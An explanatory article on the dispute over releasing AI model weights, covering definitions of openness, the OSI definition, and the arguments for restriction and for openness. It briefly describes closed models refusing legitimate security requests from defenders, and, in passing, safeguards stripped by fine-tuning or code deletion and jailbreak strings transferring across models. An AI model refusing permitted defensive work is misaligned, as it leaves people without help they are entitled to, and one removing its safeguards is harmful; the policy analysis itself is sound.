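# Structured Dialogues Between AI Safety and Open-Source AI Communities

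## The dispute over releasing model weights

Structured dialogues between the AI safety and open-source AI communities are organised attempts to find out exactly where the two groups disagree. The underlying question is whether to publish a model's weights, which every developer of a large AI model has to decide. One group wants limits on releasing the most powerful models for anyone to download, while the other wants such models to stay downloadable unless someone produces strong evidence against it. Since 2023, researchers, companies, campaigners and governments have worked on the question through position papers, expert meetings, public consultations and shared methods for assessing risk.

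### Weights, fine-tuning and access

The model behind a chatbot consists mostly of numbers called weights, often hundreds of billions of them. In training, developers run enormous amounts of text through the model, compare its predictions with the actual text, and adjust the weights slightly to improve its predictions. The trained weights hold everything the model has learned and determine how it answers questions. Anyone with a copy of them, suitable hardware and fairly standard software can run the model.

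The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of training a leading model from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a little further on a smaller, chosen set of examples to adapt its weights to a new purpose, costs far less. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on old case notes so that it drafts new ones in the right form. Developers use the same kind of further training to make a model refuse dangerous requests, but a person who holds the weights can undo the refusals by training the model again on examples of compliance.

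Most people use models such as ChatGPT or Claude without access to the weights. Their questions are processed on computers that the developer or a partner controls, which lets the developer control how the model is used. Anthropic, which develops Claude, automatically screens questions for signs of hacking or biological weapons work and can shut down accounts, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an MIT Technology Review article. Someone who downloads a model runs it on a machine of their choosing, without this screening. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that some downloadable models need specialised hardware while others fit on a personal device.

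Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while outsiders can use a closed model only through a service. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, including one at which customers can fine-tune a closed model through the developer's service without receiving its weights. "Open source" is a stricter label than "open-weight." In *Open Language Models*, a lecture to a Harvard class on AI safety, Lambert (2026) reserves it for models that come with their training data and code as well.

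Closed models are still slightly ahead. In October 2026 the top eight models on one widely used leaderboard were all closed, and the best open ones trailed by a few months. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that open models lag by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, and adds that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. A developer who publishes weights today is therefore releasing something close to the best model available, which was much less true when the dispute began.

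### Five properties, each with a benefit and a risk

In February 2024, a group of 25 authors from universities, companies and civil society tried to define what distinguishes open-weight models. Their paper, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024), named five properties: broader access, greater customizability, local use, no way to withdraw the model, and weak monitoring.

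The clearest benefit of releasing model weights is broader access. Universities and start-ups that could never afford to train a leading model can build on an existing one, and Bengio and colleagues consider this critical if poorer regions are to take part in AI development at all. Criminals get the same access. Developers can try to restrict who downloads a model, but this achieves little, as Meta discovered in March 2023. It had offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but copies were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. Some people still lack the skill or computing power to use the weights.

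Developers can customize an open-weight model through fine-tuning and related techniques, adapting it to a minority language or to legal drafting, for example, without asking anyone's permission. They can also overrule the original developer about what the model should and should not do. Kapoor and colleagues count this as a benefit, since otherwise one company decides for everybody. They mention researchers who wanted to simulate human behaviour, including toxic speech, and whose work most closed models would have blocked. The risk is that malicious users can train the safeguards away. Kapoor and colleagues point out that closed models have a similar problem when customers may fine-tune them, but the developer of a closed model can at least stop offering fine-tuning.

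Local use matters most to organizations with confidential data, such as hospitals and banks, which can run the model on their own machines and never send a record to an outside company. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department agency that studied open-weight models in 2024, listed this confidentiality among the benefits of such models. Attackers can also probe a local copy in private for as long as they like. Bengio and colleagues warn that the weaknesses attackers find may also exist in similar closed models, which would have been harder to study directly.

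Releasing a model's weights is permanent. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private disks and other sites. The developer also cannot force a fix on people who already run a flawed version, so it cannot undo the release if it misjudged how dangerous the model is. But permanence is useful to scientists, because a downloaded model stays the same and they can repeat experiments on it. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and nobody outside the company can then repeat experiments that depended on them.

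Of the features of open-weight models, weak monitoring is the hardest to defend as a benefit. By default, the developer cannot see how people use the model, so misuse goes unnoticed unless it happens on a hosting service that is willing to cooperate. The developer also lacks the usage logs that closed companies use to improve their products. But users are free of a supplier's automated misuse filters, and that can help them defend against cyberattacks. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a columnist for the education company DeepLearning.AI recalls how closed models failed Hugging Face when it was defending itself after an accidental cyberattack from OpenAI. Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Two closed models then refused security requests from the columnist's own team. These anecdotes come from an advocate and do not show how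 often the same filters stop attackers, but they do show that filters can hinder defenders.

In each of the five cases, the same mechanism produces both benefits and harms, so a list of pros and cons cannot settle the dispute without estimates of how large each is. Kapoor and colleagues therefore proposed a six-step method for estimating marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose.

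### Restriction advocates and openness advocates

Restriction advocates hold that developers should withhold the weights of some highly capable models, or release them only under conditions. They fear misuse, above all for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and loss of control, in which very powerful AI systems act against human wishes and nobody can stop them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the case about misuse in *Our position on open-weights models*, which the company published in July 2026. He argues that an attacker with a sufficiently capable model might quickly turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while the defence would take years to organise. Amodei wants mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and denies ever having sought a ban on open weights. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply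 to Open Weight Models*, published in Tech Policy Press, goes further and proposes outlawing open-weight models that have failed a safety assessment. It argues that US law can reach the platforms and cloud companies through which most people would get them.

Openness advocates hold that developers should normally release weights and that limits need strong evidence. They most fear the concentration of power in a few firms or states. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* (2023) accepts that open models carry risks but calls the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Many advocates also argue that openness can improve safety. Microsoft's joint open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), contends that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, because intruders can breach those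 models and they can go wrong in ways outsiders cannot detect. It adds that open weights let many more people look for flaws.

Neither group is uniform, and some people don't fit well into either. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* treats an AI takeover as the biggest worry, but argues that open weights, all else equal, reduce that danger by speeding up safety research and making the public more aware of AI. Elizabeth Seger was the lead author of a 2023 paper that became a standard reference for the misuse argument. In October 2026 Seger, by then at the Tony Blair Institute, told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. Amodei also fears concentrated power and ranks it above misuse, but his concern is authoritarian governments with the strongest models.

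Supporters of openness also disagree among themselves. Mozilla noted in *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* that the more than 1,800 people who signed its statement held differing views on open-source AI. Researchers at the AI Now Institute, a group critical of the large technology companies, value openness as a way to reduce those companies' control over AI. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which all signed the 2026 letter, seem unlikely to share that goal. Even a developer committed to publishing weights may delay a release. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 to test and strengthen its safeguards.

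Companies on both sides of the dispute have commercial interests in it. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies selling access to closed models stand to gain when governments scrutinise open ones. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules end up protecting the largest firms from competitors. But Nvidia, whose chief executive wants the United States to develop more open models, sells the chips that run them. A commercial motive does not make a claim false, but it is a reason to check the claim more carefully.

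### Cruxes, and three kinds of disagreement

People in long arguments tend to give many reasons, most of which don't affect their conclusions. A crux is a belief that, if it changed, would change a person's conclusion. Suppose two flatmates, Maria and Tom, disagree about whether to buy a car together. Maria wants to because the bus is slow, parking is free, and it would be nice to drive to the coast. But she would drop the idea if the city opened its planned tram line next spring, so her crux is the belief that the tram is not coming soon. Driving to the coast is not a crux, since she would want the car without it. If Tom, who is against buying, would change his mind on learning that the city had cancelled the tram, they share a crux and can ask the transport office about the tram instead of arguing about parking. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a non-profit that teaches reasoning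 techniques, built an exercise called double crux around finding such shared beliefs.

The same test applies to open weights. An openness advocate may support a release because she believes the model gives attackers almost nothing they could not already find on the web. That belief is a crux only if good evidence against it would turn her against the release. In that case, researchers know to measure how much the model adds to what attackers can already find.

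How to handle a disagreement depends on whether it concerns facts, words or values. The disagreement over who benefits from wide access to capable models is factual. The companies that signed the 2026 letter argue that such access strengthens defenders, while Amodei thinks it at least as likely that attackers gain more. Evidence could in principle show either to be wrong, but both could also be right about different threats, since the letter discusses cybersecurity and Amodei's main example is biology.

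Disagreements about words can look like disagreements about substance, but resolving them takes no evidence. For example, two people might agree on every effect of a law that kept any model off the market until it passed a safety test, yet one might call it a ban on open weights and the other a product standard. They could resolve this by dropping the labels and describing the effects.

Disagreements about values are harder to resolve than disagreements about facts. Two people may accept the same estimates of how much a release would raise the chance of a serious attack and how far it would spread economic power, yet disagree about whether the trade is worth making. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that the balance depends on the decision-makers' tolerance for risk, even for models not capable enough to be dangerous. No experiment will settle that disagreement, but the two people can still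 state the trade openly and perhaps find an arrangement both can accept, such as a staged release, in which the developer opens the model step by step as evidence of its safety accumulates.

### Main exercises, 2023 to 2026

- **September 2023:** Seger and colleagues publish their paper on the risks of releasing highly capable models.
- **October 2023:** Mozilla publishes the *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*.
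- **February 2024:** Kapoor and colleagues publish the five properties and the six-step risk method.
- **February 2024:** Mozilla and Columbia University hold the first Columbia Convening, on what openness in AI means.
- **March 2024:** Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology urge caution in regulating open models, during a Commerce Department consultation.
- **July 2024:** The NTIA publishes its report on open-weight models after that consultation.
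- **November 2024:** A second Columbia Convening takes up openness and safety together.
- **August 2025:** OpenAI releases its gpt-oss models and reports on tests of deliberately misused, fine-tuned versions.
- **February 2026:** Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* sets out a middle path between open and closed.
- **July 2026:** More than 200 companies sign the letter that Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, dates to 24 July; Amodei replies three days later.
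- **September 2026:** The think tank CNAS brings Hugging Face, the open-model group EleutherAI and a China specialist together in *The AI Open-Weight Debate* (2026), a public discussion.

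## Agreeing on what "open" means

Disagreements about words are the easiest to resolve, so a dialogue between restriction advocates and openness advocates should start with them. Suppose one speaker at a meeting praises open-source AI because anyone can check the training data for bias, and another attacks it because anyone can train away the safeguards. They could argue all afternoon without contradicting each other, because the first is thinking of a developer who publishes everything and the second of a developer who publishes only weights.

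Companies have added to the confusion. Meta presented its Llama models as open source while keeping secret part of what went into them. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report* (2026) notes that accusations of "open washing" over Llama 2 reached the mainstream press.

### The Columbia Convening

On 29 February 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics brought more than 40 people to New York for a one-day workshop on what "open" should mean in AI. A smaller group had written a background document, so participants could start by criticising a draft diagram and a survey of earlier definitions.

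The workshop's participants came from companies such as Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, from non-profits such as EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation, and from universities. Mozilla's published list of participants includes nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and one stated aim was to unify the openness community around shared understandings. The workshop could therefore show whether supporters of openness could agree on terms among themselves, but not whether advocates of restriction would accept those terms.

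Mozilla released two summaries on 27 March. Marda (2024), in *Technical Readout*, sorted existing definitions by method. Some people place AI systems on a gradient from less to more open, others score them (for example, 7 out of 9), and others apply a pass-or-fail test. Marda did not choose among these methods, and then listed the parts of an AI system that a developer could open.

Tiwari (2024) wrote *Policy Readout* for governments, listing ten benefits of openness, from reproducible research to lower procurement costs, and asking policymakers to build standardised definitions of openness into AI standards. Tiwari also calls for independent audits and legally required risk assessments of certain AI applications, which many restriction advocates would welcome. But the document barely covers the most disputed risks. Its table of benefits and drawbacks for each component lists only malicious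 alteration and unauthorised exploitation as drawbacks of open model weights, with no mention of biological weapons or cyberattacks.

### A description for each component

The full framework, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François et al., 2024), followed in May 2024. It starts with the model, which it divides into datasets, code and weights, each with its own parts. The datasets include the large body of text for the main training run, smaller sets for fine-tuning, and records of which answers people preferred. The weights include the finished version and the checkpoints, which are copies that developers save during training. A developer can publish any of these parts and keep the rest private.

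A model needs other components before anyone can use it as a product, and Basdevant and colleagues call the whole a system. The system includes the chips, drivers and software libraries that run the model, as well as the user interface, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and the logs of how people use it. Licences, documentation and safeguards can apply to any part. If a company built a chatbot on an open-weight model and added a secret filter to block dangerous answers, the chatbot as a whole would not be open, even though the model's weights were.

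The method distinguishes between releases that share the same label. EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each of its 16 Pythia models, along with tools for reconstructing the exact training data. Meta published the weights of Llama 2 but not its training data. People have called both "open", but scientists can use only Pythia to study how a model changes during training. Marda points out that some benefits also require several components at once. For example, reproducing research may require the code, data and weights.

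Basdevant and colleagues deliberately did not say how much openness is enough, which probably made agreement easier. Their co-authors included Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Stefano Maffulli, the head of the Open Source Initiative. Five months later, the two organisations disagreed publicly about what counts as open source.

The framework is less neutral on safety, however. One of its four founding principles is that nobody can assess safety thoroughly by examining a model alone, because so much depends on where and how people use it. This is reasonable for a bank's chatbot, but a restriction advocate would reply that an attacker who downloads the weights can run the model without the bank's filter, so the model alone is what needs examining. Basdevant and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty in an appendix, which lists the removal of safeguards from public weights as an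 unresolved problem. Both sides could use the framework's vocabulary, but restriction advocates would have good reason to reject that principle.

A journal version, *Unpacking Open Source Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2026, after a second convening in November 2024 had turned to safety. François and colleagues again decline to give a definitive list of requirements and present shared terms as the main goal. Columbia IGP's *Openness as Antidote* (2026) connects the article to that summer's dispute over open weights, in which the signatories of the July letter asked the US government not to impose early restrictions.

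OpenUK observes that people increasingly say "open weight" where they used to say "open source". *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) proposes "open spectrum AI" for systems that are free and public to some degree. The term accurately describes the whole range, but it does not indicate whether a system's weights are public, which is usually what the safety dispute is about.

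### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since the 1990s, wanted a pass-or-fail test. According to the OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025), Maffulli compared open source to a gate, in that systems can differ in many ways but each either meets the minimum or does not. Specialists still confuse this approach with treating openness as a spectrum. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), for example, cites the OSI's definition as one that uses a spectrum.

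Version 1.0 of the definition, which the Open Source Initiative published on 28 October 2024, requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make those freedoms real, the developer must provide three things:

- **Parameters:** the weights and other settings that result from training.
- **Code:** the complete source code for preparing the data and for training and running the system.
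- **Data information:** enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The same rule applies to a developer that offers only weights. To call them "open source weights", it must also supply the code and the data information.

The third requirement does not oblige developers to release all their data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguishes four classes of data. Developers must share any data that they may legally pass on. They must say where to get data that is public or on sale. They must describe data that they cannot share, such as patient records, in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients.

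The OSI reached this position partly by vote. In early 2024, four groups of volunteers each examined one AI system and voted on which components a person would need to use, study, modify and share it. Their votes ranked training datasets as only "maybe required". OSI staff set the cut-off just above that category, which they called an arbitrary choice in their own report. They wanted to see whether a definition without compulsory data would let in models like Llama.

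Volunteers then reviewed 13 systems, but most could not find the documents they needed to finish. Pythia passed, as did the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo, Google's T5 and two models from the LLM360 project. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. The definition therefore excluded the models its drafters had worried about, even though it did not require all the data.

Many open-source veterans were still unhappy. In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, Schneier (2024) argued that training data is a neural network's source code because it programs the model, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) objected that the public could not reproduce how the system was built. Kühn blamed the OSI's decision that some existing system had to qualify, and wanted the OSI to issue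 recommendations until the field was better understood. Kühn was unsure whether fully public data was the only acceptable answer, and guessed that finding an acceptable one would take at least a decade.

The OSI answered that a trained model is unlike ordinary software, because developers can modify it without the original data. It added that developers cannot always legally share the data they train on. Some patients let developers train on their records but not publish them, and EU copyright law permits some training on protected works but not their redistribution. The OSI argued that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche.

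The OSI has the better case on modifying models, which people routinely do without the original data, but its critics are more persuasive on studying them. Someone who wants to know whether a model's training data included the answers to a test needs the data, and a description may not be enough. The OSI accepts that training data is important for study. At least one model would have met a stricter definition, since by 2025 the OSI was describing OLMo as trained entirely on open datasets.

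Meta objected from the opposite direction, saying that no single definition existed and that older ones could not capture the complexity of AI models, according to Axios' *Meta, OSI tussle over definition of open source AI* (2024). The OSI cannot stop anyone from using the label.

A year later, FOSS Force's *Avoid OSAID* (2025) returned to two early critics, Amanda Brock of OpenUK and Bruce Perens, who wrote the original open-source definition. Neither had changed their mind. Brock now avoids the phrase "open source AI" where possible and would define openness only for individual components, which is close to the Columbia group's starting position.

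### Three hard cases

The terms are useful only if people can apply them to awkward cases. The table classifies three arrangements by what outsiders can do.

| | Public weights, secret data | Closed model, deep researcher access | Closed model, customer fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can download the weights** | Anyone | Nobody | Nobody |
| **Who can train the model further** | Anyone with suitable hardware | Chosen researchers, if the developer agrees | Customers, through the developer's service |
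| **Who outside can see the training data** | Nobody | Chosen researchers, if the developer agrees | Nobody |
| **Can the developer end access?** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Open source by the OSI's definition?** | No, unless the developer supplies data information and code | No | No |
| **Classification** | Open-weight | Closed, with structured access | Closed, with fine-tuning access |

A model with public weights and secret training data is open-weight, whatever its licence. Half of the ten most-used models in a Mozilla survey have licences approved by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), but the OSI's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that this does not make them open-source AI. For someone assessing misuse, the missing data matters much less. The Centre for Future Generations argues that people need the weights to repurpose a model, and that technical access to them is a more pressing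 concern than legal restrictions on their use.

Deep researcher access can reveal more than downloading the weights would. Researchers working on the developer's computers might examine both the model's internal workings and its training records. The model is still closed, because the developer chooses the researchers and can end their access. Giving them copies of the weights is riskier, because a leak, like that of Meta's first LLaMA model, would make the model open-weight.

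A closed model that customers can fine-tune is harder to classify, because some customers may weaken its safeguards, as they could with an open-weight model. But they have to send their training examples to the developer, who can inspect the examples, monitor how people use the altered model and withdraw it.

Scores can hide this difference. On access to weights, Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index* gives three points to a model with open weights and two to a closed model available through the developer's API. Neighbouring levels are always one point apart, though only the step to open weights is irreversible. This scoring may suit buyers comparing products, but people debating a release should record separately who can download the model, who can fine-tune it and who can withdraw access.

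### Which quarrels end

With these terms, people can describe Llama 2 without arguing about whether it is open. Its weights were public, but its training data was not, and it failed the OSI's test. Basdevant and colleagues listed the difference between open weights and open source as a point of agreement in 2024. Both sides can also directly describe the access some researchers have to a closed model, which weakens the claim that this access makes the model open.

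Fixed terms also stop each side from using arguments that apply to a different kind of release. An openness advocate defending a weights-only release can point to local use and customisation, but cannot promise that outsiders can rebuild the model or check its training data. A restriction advocate seeking to withhold the weights of a few very capable models cannot fairly describe open-source AI in general as the danger, because the models that passed the OSI's review in 2024 were mostly small research models.

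The dispute over training data continues because the "open source" label has legal consequences. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some requirements, and the OSI says lawmakers struggled to define which systems should qualify. If withholding training data disqualifies a model, its developer may face duties that a competitor avoids. Lawmakers could settle the matter by listing the components a developer must publish for each exemption, but they would still have to decide how much transparency to require in return.

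Neither the Columbia framework nor the OSI's definition resolves the safety dispute, because both classify a release by what the developer publishes and on what terms, not by what the model can do. A weak model and a very dangerous one could receive the same classification. The OSI left safety out on purpose and calls it a separate conversation. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* takes capability into account. It covers only open-weight models whose capabilities in risky areas approach or match the best available, so that its demands do not burden everyone else. Two people can agree that a model fits this description and still disagree about whether its developer should have published the weights.

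## Writing out each side's argument

Once two people agree on what a developer has released, they can discuss whether it should have been released. Each may know only a crude version of the other's answer, such as "they want to ban open source" or "they don't care about bioweapons". A better start is to write each argument as a short list of premises leading to a conclusion, in words its supporters would accept. A reader should be able to reject any one premise while accepting the rest, because that shows where the reader disagrees.

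Three documents from the last months of 2023 suit this exercise. In September, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued for restriction in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. In October, Mozilla led a joint statement supporting openness. In December, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) gave more detailed arguments for openness in *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, a Stanford University brief for policymakers that drew on a workshop. The two sides had some contact, as Stella Biderman of EleutherAI commented on a draft of Seger's paper and then signed Mozilla's statement.

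### The case for restriction

Seger was then a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). More than 20 people put their names to the paper, though not all of them endorse every claim in it. By "open-source" they mean that anyone can download a model's weights and architecture, whatever the licence says, so their argument concerns open-weight models. It runs as follows:

1. Some highly capable models that developers are likely to build soon could help people cause extreme harm.
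2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards and the developer cannot take the model back.
3. Publishing the weights of such models is likely to help attackers more than defenders.
4. Developers can secure many of the benefits of openness in less risky ways.
5. Therefore, developers should not publish the weights of some of these models, at least initially.

Extreme harm here means serious physical harm or disruption to key functions of society. Seger and colleagues cite an earlier definition whose examples are tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Their evidence that models were becoming capable of such harm was only suggestive. An expert testing GPT-4 before its release used it to generate the formula of a new molecule and order the substance to their own house. After biosecurity experts tested Claude, Anthropic reported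 that such models probably added little to the danger of biological misuse at the time but could add more within two or three years.

A sceptic can answer that someone who receives a molecule by post does not yet have a weapon, and that forecasts are not findings. Seger and colleagues avoid much of this criticism because they ask only that developers assess each new model and be willing to withhold it if it is too risky. They do not claim that any existing model is. This makes their premise hard to reject, but it leaves open how much risk is too much, so two people could agree that some models are too dangerous to release and still disagree about which ones. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to the US Senate that open release should stop above some threshold of capability. Pablo Chavez, writing for the think tank CEPA, replied that such a threshold would be hard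 to set.

Hardly anyone disputes that release is permanent, and Seger and colleagues give reasons to find this more worrying. Anyone could switch off the safety filter on Stable Diffusion, an image generator, by deleting one line of code. Misuse is also cheap. They estimate that training the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta $1.7 million to $3.4 million, but that running it on a 750-word prompt costs a user at most six cents. Users may also have a reason to refuse safety updates, which often stop an AI model from doing something they wanted, whereas updates to ordinary software usually make it work better.

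An openness advocate can accept all of this and still argue that withholding a model's weights only delays the problem, because the weights will leak or somebody else will publish an equivalent model. The paper itself contains evidence for this objection. Seger and colleagues expect frequent leaks, since a large model's weights fit into a file that is easy to copy. They also report that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 fell from at least $4.6 million in 2020 to about $450,000 in 2022.

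Their answer is in the words "at least initially". A delay gives society time to prepare, and a model that is too dangerous today may be safe to release once better defences exist. This is reasonable if the delay is long enough and somebody uses it. In late 2026 the best open-weight models are only a few months behind the closed ones, so one developer's restraint gains little time unless the others hold back too.

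The claim about attackers and defenders matters because openness has a good record in ordinary software. Seger and colleagues use Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe's framework for judging when publishing knowledge helps people who would misuse it more than people who would stop them. The answer depends on whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, how well each side can apply it, how many people will work on defences, whether good fixes exist, and how easily those fixes spread. Software does well on these tests because attackers can often find a flaw by themselves, a patch usually removes it completely, and automatic updates deliver the patch. AI models do worse because developers often cannot find the cause of a fault inside the model, their fixes are partial, and nobody can make users install them.

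This comparison is about flaws in the AI model, but an attacker's target may be ordinary software, which its owners can still patch. Bommasani and colleagues point out that Google had used AI models to find far more weaknesses in open-source software, and they expect wide access to such models to help defenders. Seger and colleagues could reply that some threats, such as fraud or a new pathogen, can't be fixed with a software patch, and that stopping them may require institutional changes that take years. Seger and colleagues call their conclusion tentative and say that the balance will vary with each model and use, so the two sides should discuss the premise one threat at a time.

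### Structured access as a substitute for release

The claim that developers can get the benefits of openness in other ways depends largely on structured access. Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, starts from the fact that a model is both a file and a tool. Developers who share the file give up control of the tool. If they keep the file on their own computers, they can still let people use the tool under rules that allow some uses and not others.

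The rules consist of use controls, which determine who may use the model and for what, and modification controls, which stop users from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. Shevlane compares this to laboratories that print DNA to order. They screen each order for dangerous sequences and send customers the DNA while keeping the printer.

Shevlane argues that developers cannot limit a model to good uses by publishing some parts and keeping back the risky ones. Microsoft researchers tried this with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but users who found a substitute online could use it for any purpose.

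Seger and colleagues go through the benefits of openness and propose a substitute for each:

- **Outside checks on safety:** Developers could give auditors and researchers special access, pay the public for reporting dangerous behaviour, and release larger versions of a model in stages while watching how people use each one.
- **New applications:** Outside programmers could write plugins, which connect a model to other services, and the developer or an auditor could review them. Selected companies could download the weights after a background check.
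- **A wider say over AI:** Companies could put major decisions to citizens' assemblies or elected oversight boards, and governments could regulate the companies.

Seger and colleagues admit these substitutes do not recover everything. When OpenAI offered rewards for reports of faults in ChatGPT, it received more than 1,500 submissions but learned of few problems that its own testers had missed. They also worry that a company will favour friendly researchers or steer research by deciding what each researcher may see. They suggest an independent body could choose who gets access.

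Much of the criticism of structured access, including some from safety researchers, is about whether companies will provide enough of it. External testers usually get only black-box access, which means they can send a model questions and read its answers but cannot look inside it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) rejects this as a basis for serious audits. Benjamin Bucknall, who co-wrote it, had also worked on Seger's paper. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) likewise describes the access companies offered as too shallow and inflexible for much outside research.

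Two years later, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) noted some improvement, such as longer test periods and access to models' written reasoning. But it found that evaluators still get inconsistent access, little information they can verify, and days rather than weeks for their work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

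Charnock and colleagues think companies can give evaluators more access. The highest of the three levels they describe lets evaluators examine a model's internal workings, fine-tune it and see comprehensive information about how the developer built it. Companies fear that evaluators will leak secrets or misuse a version without safeguards, but other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, activity logs and confidentiality agreements. Some technical tools for protecting a model during this kind of access are still too slow or cumbersome for wide use.

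Companies have therefore delivered only part of what the argument for restriction depends on. Better research access would also not help a hospital that refuses to send patient records to an outside company. Shevlane considered giving such users a local copy with built-in locks, but called it an uphill struggle because people have so much control over software on their own machines.

### The case for openness

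Mozilla's statement is less than a page long. It defends openness in general and does not tell a developer what to do with a particular model. Bommasani and colleagues fill in much of the missing detail. Together, the two documents support this argument:

1. Researchers have found little solid evidence that open-weight models add much risk beyond closed models and existing technology.
2. People can misuse closed models too.
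3. Keeping models closed concentrates power in a few companies.
4. Several proposed rules would burden open developers most without reducing risk much.
5. Therefore, governments should support open models, monitor their risks, and consult open developers before imposing rules that affect them.

Bommasani and colleagues support the claim about evidence by asking what holds criminals back. They argue that propagandists can already write false stories, and that their main difficulty is spreading them. The text of a fraudulent email is usually harmless, and any malicious software attached to it has to get past filters and the computer's own defences. Studies of biological weapons had shown models giving out information that was also on Wikipedia, and an attacker would still need a laboratory and the skill to use it. In each case they look for a better place to intervene than the model, such as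 social media platforms or companies that sell DNA. Their test is marginal risk, and two months later Kapoor and colleagues proposed their six-step method for assessing it.

Advocates of restriction will object that evidence about 2023 models reveals little about much stronger ones. If release is irreversible, a government that waits for proof of serious harm will get that proof too late to act. Openness advocates can reply that people could justify almost any restriction by citing harms nobody has observed yet. Mozilla took up this point in the March 2024 US consultation, saying it would challenge claims about "unknown unknown" security risks.

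Neither reply shows how dangerous future models will be. Bommasani and colleagues call for more research and do not treat weak evidence as proof of safety. The two sides disagree about what developers should do until the results arrive. A person's answer depends on whether they would rather risk releasing a dangerous model or withholding a harmless one.

Both sides cite the same experiment on the weaknesses of closed models. In July 2023, researchers used the public weights of Llama 2 and another open model to find strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights were secret. The experiment supports both Bommasani and colleagues' conclusion that the safeguards of closed models are weak and Seger and colleagues' conclusion that publishing one model can expose the weaknesses of others.

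The failure of safeguards on closed models does not show that closed and open models are equally easy to misuse, because a closed developer can respond to an attack. Bommasani and colleagues accept that such a developer can restrict access when it discovers misuse. They also note that companies offering voice cloning can ask for a credit card and trace a fake recording to the person who made it. They claim only that calling models "open" or "closed" exaggerates the difference, since the safeguards on closed models also fail. Researchers can measure how often those safeguards fail compared with how often people strip the safeguards from open models.

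The argument about power partly concerns who decides which uses of a model are acceptable. Bommasani and colleagues warn that closed developers may also shape the markets for products built on their models. Open developers also tend to disclose more information. In a 2023 index of developers' disclosure, they scored 20 percentage points higher on average than closed developers.

Seger and colleagues doubt that publishing weights redistributes much power. Training a leading model cost between $10 million and $100 million at the time, so people who downloaded one still could not afford to build the next one. The original developer could also copy their improvements into its own products and hire the best contributors. Shevlane adds that "democratising" AI can mean either letting many people use a model freely or letting people decide collectively how everyone may use it. Publishing the weights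 achieves the first but undermines the second, because nobody can enforce a common rule on copies they do not control. Free access also may not favour less powerful people, since employees are not in a position to install AI surveillance on their employers.

An openness advocate can answer that keeping weights private also lacks democratic control, because the companies that hold them make the rules if no public body supervises them. Shevlane recognises this and wants governments or independent bodies to set standards for access. The strength of the argument about power therefore depends on whether those bodies exist and do their job, and anyone who expects them to fail has good reason to prefer public weights.

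The complaint about unfair burdens is that rules that look neutral can be harder on open developers. Two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, had proposed a law that could make developers liable for harm done with their models. A closed developer can limit that liability by monitoring its users, which an open developer cannot do. Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about watermarks, the hidden signals that identify text as machine-made, because fine-tuning removes them. They also observe that developers who publish their training data risk copyright lawsuits that more secretive competitors avoid.

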